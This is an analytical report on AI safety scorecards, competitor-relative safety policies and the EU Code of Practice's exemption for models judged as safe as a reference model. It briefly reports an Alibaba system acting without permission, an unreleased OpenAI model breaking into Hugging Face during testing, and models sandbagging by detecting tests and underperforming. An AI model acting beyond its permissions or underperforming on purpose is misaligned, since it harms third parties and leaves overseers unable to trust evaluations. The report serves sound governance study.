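The institute gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from companies' own publications, research papers, test results and the press. It also sent each company a survey about matters that companies rarely make public. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and they hold the bottom four places.

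Companies with poor safety practices may be less willing to answer the institute's survey. But not answering also lowers a company's grade, both directly, because answering is one of the 37 indicators, and indirectly, because reviewers have less evidence of good practices. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, because companies seldom reveal this.

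The institute cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful. Ofwat can demand figures from water companies and fine them for lying, but Severn Trent and Southern Water misreported theirs for years.

Some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. To grade companies on current harms, the reviewers used safety tests from Stanford University and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as well as lawsuits and journalism. xAI received an F in this domain after reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors. A company has less control over such evidence than over its own policy documents. But the reviewers considered the tests fairly basic, and several noted that serious harm to users occurs despite good results on them.

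### Raising a grade by publishing more

Suppose a company has a D in every domain. It has an internal safety policy, a whistleblowing procedure and written rules for how its models should behave, but has published none of them. It then publishes all three and changes nothing else.

| Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | D (1.0) | C (2.0) |
| Governance and accountability | D (1.0) | C (2.0) |
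| Information sharing | D (1.0) | B (3.0) |
| The other three domains | D (1.0 each) | D (1.0 each) |
| Overall | D (1.0) | D+ (1.67) |

With 1.67, the company would take fourth place from Meta, although its models are as safe or dangerous as before.

On its web page for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute lists ways companies can "improve their future scores with relatively modest effort". It advises Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full safety framework. Other advice would require real changes. For example, the institute advises OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's internal safety advisory group.

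Publishing a policy is not always gaming the scorecard, because outsiders can then check whether the company follows it. Disclosure can also count against a company, since an honest account of an incident gives reviewers something to criticise. The reviewers seem to have allowed for this in at least one case, when they noted that an Alibaba system had acted without permission but credited the company with handling the problem properly and being open about its models' tendency to misbehave. Even so, a company can choose which test results to publish, much as surgeons graded by report cards could choose their patients.

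### Has reputational pressure worked?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for public assessment. It cites research suggesting that companies often respond to such assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. If one company makes a commitment, its rivals also find it harder to argue that the commitment is impractical. A detailed assessment shows each company what it is missing and gives regulators and investors a starting point.

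Companies show some signs of paying attention to the Index. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He said more than half of them took part this time, after little or no interest at first. Tegmark has an obvious reason to think well of the survey, and a company can answer it without making its models safer.

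A better example is Meta, whose grade rose after it published a more detailed safety framework. But the institute notes that several companies published or updated frameworks as US and EU legal deadlines approached, so Meta might have published its own without the Index.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. The falls do not prove that conduct got worse, because the institute had added indicators for major incidents and military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel. But the leading companies also weakened their pledges to pause development when their models become too dangerous, even though reviewers value such pledges highly. It is hard to know whether the decline would have been worse without the grading, because there are no similar ungraded companies for comparison. Research on surgeons' report cards, by contrast,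 could compare New York and Pennsylvania, which issued them, with other states.

### Twelve frameworks and a peer ceiling

The assessment by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI was narrower than the Index. It covered only the text of the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after promising to do so at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

The researchers based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks and governing the whole process. Unlike the institute, the researchers published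 the reasons for every score.

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, but the study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. They call this the peer ceiling. A simplified example with three companies and three equally weighted criteria shows how it works:

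| Criterion | Company X | Company Y | Company Z | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a senior executive in charge of risk | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Describes how a model could cause harm | 10% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Provides for outside audits | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 37% | 25% | 33% | 58% |

No company scores above 37%, but together they show that 58% is possible.

For the real frameworks, the peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median. In governance, the ceiling was 75% and the median was 20%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. Anthropic, for example, scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Comparing companies this way can rebut a company's claim that nobody could do better, and it doesn't require a judgement about how safe is safe enough.

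As a practical target, 54% is probably somewhat too high, because provisions that work in different companies may not all work in one. The researchers also relied on judgement, so taking the highest score on each criterion tends to select the scores where they were generous, just as a frontier yardstick tends to be set by lucky firms.

The peer ceiling is also limited to what at least one company already does. No framework scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and all twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company will accept. Copying the best competitor would leave both gaps largely open. The researchers could see these gaps only because they took their criteria from other industries.

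A good framework does not guarantee good conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. Its draft framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded those on hacking ability, and the final framework, published the following month, left the limits out. A company may also do more than its framework promises. Legal penalties could narrow the gap between frameworks and conduct. According to the study, a California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

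### Why scorecards disagree

Whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on the scorecard. Like the Index, AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed more than companies' frameworks.

| Scorecard | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) |

Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework made more explicit commitments to work out how its models could cause harm and to monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases that let the company decide later. The other two scorecards also credited published safety research and reports on particular models, where Google DeepMind does better than Meta.

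Two scorecards that disagree can therefore both be right. But a company can cite whichever one rates it higher, just as water companies could appeal to whichever statistical method made them look efficient. Agreement between scorecards can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share sources. For example, the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the institute's own reviewers decided the grades.

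### A legal minimum based on the best performers

American air pollution law makes a similar comparison binding. From 1970 the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous pollutants enough to protect health with an ample margin of safety. The agency struggled to decide how much was safe, and in twenty years it regulated only seven pollutants. In 1990 Congress told it to start from what the cleanest plants were already doing.

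For an industry with at least 30 plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12% have achieved, counting only plants for which the EPA has data. For smaller industries, the EPA averages the best five plants. A new plant has to match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA can set a stricter limit if the cost is reasonable, but it cannot use cost to justify a weaker one.

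Suppose an industry has 50 plants. The best 12% are six plants, which emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 units of mercury. Their average is 4, so the EPA cannot set a limit above 4, even if a typical plant emits 20. Two of the six best plants emit more than 4.

The EPA tried to soften this rule by arguing that every plant that installs the same equipment as the best plants should be able to meet the limit. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. EPA* (2001), holding that "achieved" refers to what the best plants actually emit, even if some other plants can't match it with the same equipment. In a 2007 case about brick and ceramics kilns, the court ruled that the EPA also could not ignore causes of low emissions other than equipment, such as cleaner raw materials.

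The court does allow for normal variation. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (1999), it accepted that a level "achieved in practice" could mean one that a plant achieves even under the worst foreseeable conditions. Otherwise the plant whose performance set the standard could violate it when conditions got worse.

The EPA calculates the limit for each pollutant separately, so the cleanest plants for mercury need not be the cleanest for lead. Companies have complained that this produces a "Frankenplant", a combination of results that no real plant has achieved. The court has upheld the method anyway. A peer ceiling combines results in the same way, but it uses only the best score on each criterion and not an average of several good ones. The choice makes a large difference to the target. With only twelve frameworks, the Clean Air Act's method would use the best five:

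| How to set the target | Score |
|---|---|
| Median framework | 18% |
| Average of the best five overall | 26% |
| Average of the best five in each of the four groups | 29% |
| Best framework overall | 34% |
| Best framework in each of the four groups | 38% |
| Best framework on each of the 65 criteria | 54% |

A regulator could defend any of these as "what the best companies do". As the regulator divides the work more finely, the target becomes more demanding, and it becomes less certain that a single company could meet all of it.

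The Clean Air Act also depends on measured emissions, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments. Under the courts' reading, a promise to cut emissions would not count until a plant had cut them. A similar rule for AI would need evidence of what companies do, such as the results of outside tests or audits.

Congress, too, combined comparison with an absolute standard. Within eight years of setting a limit, the EPA has to assess the remaining risk and tighten the limit if people still lack an ample margin of safety. This second step matters most in an industry where even the best plants are dangerous.

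### First in the Index, but "not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They object that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it.

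*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories include safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre, its president, and David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers for the institute's Index, which had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier.

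The two verdicts are compatible. First place means that Anthropic scored better than eight other companies, but its C+ and its D+ for existential safety show that the reviewers thought it was far from safe. The signatories don't claim that its rivals are safer. They write that the rivals are also racing towards superintelligence, and they single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had made a similar point in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), writing that a company can "both be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

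Anthropic has defended itself mainly by comparing itself with other AI companies. In September, after a researcher resigned and accused it of gambling with people's lives, the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The Index broadly supports that claim, but the claim could be true even if the whole industry's safeguards were too weak.

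Ten days after the statement, a spokesperson defended the company more generally, telling Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic had sought to create a "race to the top on safety" and make safety "something on which AI companies compete". If that works, the good a leading company does extends beyond its own models, because its competitors improve too. But a leader can also weaken safety at other companies. One of the Index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat from its own framework had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

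## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Under their safety frameworks, some AI companies compare themselves with competitors when deciding how well to protect their own models. The company, not a regulator, chooses which competitors to consider, judges the evidence about them and decides what to change.

Companies usually justify these policies by citing marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to the risk other developers' systems already pose. If a rival's model already helps people plan cyberattacks, a company may argue that blocking the same help in its own model would protect few people.

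### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous capabilities: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It set four conditions:

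- it has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did
- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out. Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions before a release, when a group of company leaders advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the framework, the group considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The four conditions do not apply to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could affect the advice without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered a requirement.

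The clause still seems to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August, after an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. But OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement, and it is unclear whether the new version will keep the clause.

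Google DeepMind and Meta also referred to other developers in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what others did, but it did not set conditions like OpenAI's. Meta assigned a model its highest risk level only if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan, which would be hard to show if a rival's model already enabled it. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

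### Marginal to what?

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), explains that a company can measure the risk its model adds against a baseline, which can be the world at some past date, its own previous model or a competitor's model. GovAI notes that the absolute risk of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare, but comparisons can be meaningful even when nobody knows the underlying probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observes that a fixed baseline is clear and consistent but could hold a developer back if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

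A moving baseline lets small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose companies release ten models in turn, and each adds two serious cyberattacks to the yearly total. A company that compares its model only with the previous one might consider two more attacks acceptable, but by the tenth model there would be 20 more attacks a year than before the first release.

OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed baselines for some of their capability thresholds. To decide whether a model gives beginners dangerous help with biological weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for one of its weapons thresholds. They can therefore recognise a capability as dangerous even if every rival's model has it too. Competitors matter later, when the companies decide what to do about the danger.

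### How Anthropic's exception grew

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's blog, describes how the exceptions to this promise changed. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it.

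Version 2 of Anthropic's safety policy, from October 2024, had a much wider exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did this, it would also press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now distinguishes between what it will do regardless of what other companies do and what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, but does not promise to achieve this alone.

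Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic previously started from a high level of future safeguards, which it could reduce if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in use.

### When Anthropic would follow its competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, lists three situations in which competitors affect what the company must do. Two concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

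| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
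| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promises to delay do not cover a close race in which even one competitor is careless, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and not all its competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table does not cover, but it does not commit to it.

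The evidence will also be hard to get. Suppose five competitors have highly capable models and are all careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one. Its chance of getting strong evidence about all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

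### Stating the absolute risk

A company that describes only its marginal risk can make a dangerous model sound harmless. Anthropic therefore has to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. It does this in risk reports, which it has promised to publish every three to six months.

If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal risk is small, it must include more in the report. It has to compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

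Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve it too.

These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse, but the company still writes the report and judges the evidence. It needs an outside reviewer only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. Williams and Freund conclude that the company is still largely "grading its own homework".

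### Rules that lower or raise protection

Suppose developers A, B and C have equally capable models and protect them at levels 8, 6 and 3 respectively on a scale of 10. One rule would let each developer lower its protection to just above the weakest developer's, or level 4 in this case. Another would require each to match the best practice it can afford, which is level 8 for A and B but only level 6 for C, a smaller company.

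| Developer | Protection now | Just above the weakest | Best affordable practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 5.7 | 3.7 | 7.3 |

OpenAI's clause resembles the rule that lowers protection, but it applies only if the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. Whether A could meet that condition depends on the kind of risk. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will probably choose C's model, because it is the easiest to misuse. A may therefore add little risk by weakening its own safeguards against cyberattacks, as long as C's model remains available.

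Accidents are different because the harm from one at A adds to the harm from any at C. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1% at level 8, 2% at level 6, 4% at level 4 and 5% at level 3. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 7.8% at the companies' current levels. If A and B fall to level 4, it rises to about 12.4%.

A second condition in OpenAI's clause, that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, should stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. But it works only if they judge themselves accurately. Suppose A and B both follow the rule, and each rates the other's safeguards correctly but its own two levels too high. B is at level 6, so A drops to 5, which it believes is 7. B then drops to 4, which it believes is 6, and A drops to 3. Each still thinks its safeguards are more protective than the other's. So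 it matters that OpenAI also promised to share evidence that its safeguards are more protective.

Anthropic's promise to adopt better safeguards at similar cost resembles the rule that raises protection. One careful company is enough to trigger it, much as one efficient firm can set a frontier yardstick. But a company can avoid copying a safeguard by arguing that it would cost too much. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing power they need, according to Constantin. A company with less computing power to spare might claim that it could not match this at similar cost.

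The rule that lowers protection is also easier to apply. A rival can learn that C's safeguards are poor by trying to get past them in the released model. But to copy A's safeguards, it needs to know how they work, how much they reduce risk and what they cost. A may keep all of this secret, especially if the details would help an attacker. Developers that want competitors to follow them therefore have to publish a good deal about their safeguards.

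### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic justifies version 3 by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, not just one. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

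The strength of this argument depends on how long the pause is and how far ahead the company was. A careful developer with a six-month lead over a careless one can pause for four months and still be first. If it needs ten months, the careless developer will be ahead for the last four. OpenAI stopped some of its training for about two weeks in August 2026, which shows that short pauses are possible but not whether a company could sustain a year-long one.

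Every developer can also think of itself as the careful one. If three companies each believe that their rivals are less responsible, none of them will pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone pause.

Williams and Freund also think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. They don't think a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release will have the same effect. They add that a company that sees a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. They also say that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. One of the AI Safety Index's reviewers had a similar concern.

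Even so, Williams and Freund ended with a more positive view than they started with. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because that could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. If Anthropic had retained the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to understate its marginal risk.

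A rule that binds every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable their systems become and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. OpenAI's competitors would have to agree, and the companies would need a way to check that everyone kept to the limits.

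### An experiment on racing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company that was developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round:

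| Points in a round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After round five, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

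The rules give the following expected points over nine rounds if each player makes the same choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, a player who must choose once for the whole race does best by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the player does best by matching the rival's choice. Both players do best if both choose Safe, but a player who chooses Safe against an Unsafe rival ends up with almost nothing.

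The experiment did not support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The main findings come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Most clearly, players reacted to their rivals' choices. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out each player's choice in round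 one. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled players who copy their rival's last move. If two copiers both start with Safe or both start with Unsafe, they repeat that move for the whole race. This suggests that Anthropic's change of starting point could matter if other companies also respond to what their competitors do. But the experiment is very different from real AI development. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a dangerous AI model can also harm people outside the company.

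### "Others do no more" in court

Companies have long defended themselves in court by pointing out that their competitors are no more careful. A well-known American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges up the east coast when a gale struck, and each tug lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed forecasts that would have led a careful captain to seek shelter.

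Few tug owners supplied their crews with radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs unseaworthy anyway, because an adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

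In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution when

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $10 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $25 million a year, so the company should adopt it even if no competitor has. What competitors do is still useful evidence of what is practical.

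Under Hand's reasoning, a company cannot excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors do no more, but this does not fully answer a company that fears being overtaken. A radio protected the tug owner's business as well as other people's cargo, and it did not slow the tug down. An AI safeguard may delay a release, and most of its benefit may go to people outside the company. If courts held every developer liable for the harm it caused, careless companies would lose some of their advantage. But a company cannot fully pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest risks.

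## The EU rule for models as safe as one already assessed

Under European Union rules, a developer that has fully assessed one AI model can skip some of the checks on another that is no more dangerous. The exemption comes from Appendix 2 of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The model used for comparison is usually an earlier one from the same developer, not a competitor's.

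### The Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to these models' capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It gives little detail on how to carry out the assessment, so independent experts wrote a more detailed Code, which the Commission published in July 2025.

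Signing the Code is voluntary, but following it gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced that it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

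In a full assessment, the developer works out how its model could cause harm, tests the model, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The assessment must always cover four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, people losing control of the model, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

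### The conditions

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* works one risk at a time. A model is a "safe reference model" for cyberattacks, for example, if it meets three conditions:

- its developer either put it on the market before the Code came out, or completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report
- the company making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards
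- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable

A new model is "similarly safe or safer" for the same risk if it also meets three:

- after looking for ways the new model could cause harm, the developer foresees no materially different risk scenario
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on quick, up-to-date benchmarks of general capability and of the capabilities relevant to that risk, though the developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk
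- there is no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable ground to think the risk is materially higher

The developer must also include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for measurement error and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

The rule ties a relative standard to an absolute one, because a safe reference model is supposed to have passed a test of its own. That test is weaker than it sounds, because the developer defines how much risk is acceptable and the AI Office only has to receive the Model Report, not approve it.

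### What the developer is spared

| Provision | What it normally requires | Wording of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.5 | Qualified outside evaluators test the model during the full assessment | Not if "the model is a similarly safe or safer model" |
| Measure 3.5 | Outside evaluators get free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | "unless the model is considered a similarly safe or safer model" |
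| Measure 7.6 | The developer updates the Model Report every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market | Not if the model qualifies "for each identified systemic risk" |
| Measure 10.2 | The developer publishes a summary of the Model Report if this helps to assess or reduce risk | "such publication is not necessary" |

A developer whose models all qualify does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

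Each exemption removes a check by someone outside the company. The developer still has to identify the risks, run its own tests, maintain its safeguards and report serious incidents. Measure 7.3 also requires it to justify in the Model Report how both models meet the conditions.

### An example with a safety margin

Suppose a developer wants to compare the cyberattack risk of two new models, P and Q, with that of a reference model. Each model answers 400 questions from a general test and 400 from a hacking test, with the questions drawn separately for each model.

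| Model | General test | Hacking test | General test plus margin | Hacking test plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70 | 40 | | | |
| P | 62 | 33 | 68 | 39 | Passes |
| Q | 63 | 38 | 69 | 44 | Fails |

Both new models score below the reference on both tests. But with 400 questions, the gap between two models' scores has a standard error of up to about 3.5 points. If the developer wants at most a 5% chance of passing a model that is really more capable on a given test, it needs a margin of nearly 6 points (about 1.645 standard errors). Adding 6 points puts Q's hacking score above the reference's 40, so Q fails.

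The Code does not specify how wide the margin should be. A longer test justifies a smaller margin. With 6,400 questions, about 1.5 points would be enough, and Q would pass with 39.5. Giving both models the same questions would also help, because a hard set of questions would then lower both scores.

With the 6-point margin, a model exactly as capable as the reference would pass the hacking test only about one time in twenty. A strict developer could therefore use the rule only for models clearly weaker than the reference. But the Code also lets developers ignore minor increases in capability, and it doesn't explain how to combine that allowance with a wide margin.

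The comparison covers more than test scores. If the reference could only answer questions, but the developer let P run programs on customers' networks without approval, P could cause harm in a materially different way and would fail despite its low scores.

### Weaker models can behave worse

The benchmarks in Appendix 2 measure what a model can do but not how it tends to behave, such as how often it refuses malicious requests. Suppose the reference model can complete 40% of hacking tasks but refuses 95% of malicious requests. An attacker who simply asks it for help then succeeds 2% of the time. If P can complete 33% of the tasks and refuses 80% of malicious requests, the attacker succeeds 6.6% of the time, more than three times as often, even though P is less capable.

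If the developer knows that P refuses less often, P fails the comparison. But only known differences count, so a developer that looks less carefully will find fewer differences that disqualify its model. The Code limits this problem by requiring the developer's tests to cover tendencies as well as capabilities. Outside evaluators might notice what the developer missed, but the exemption may keep them from ever testing P.

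P's score may also be too low. A developer usually wants its models to do well on benchmarks, but under Appendix 2 a low score for P saves the developer work. If the developer spent two months drawing out the reference's abilities and two days on P's, P would look weaker than it is. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

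The benchmarks must therefore meet the Code's general rules for testing. Developers must use the best available methods to bring out a model's full abilities and to minimise the risk of sandbagging, for example by giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. They must put at least as much effort into bringing out those abilities as people who might misuse the model would.

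Even a careful test cannot show that a model has no hidden abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, treats a single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound. On that view, scores of 33 and 40 show only that P can do at least 33% of the tasks and the reference at least 40%, so P might be able to do 45%. OpenAI also lists subtly underperforming when instructed as an example of the lowest of its three levels of ability relevant to loss of control.

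### References that nobody fully assessed

Models released before 10 July 2025, when the Code came out, can serve as references without a full assessment. At the time, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market.

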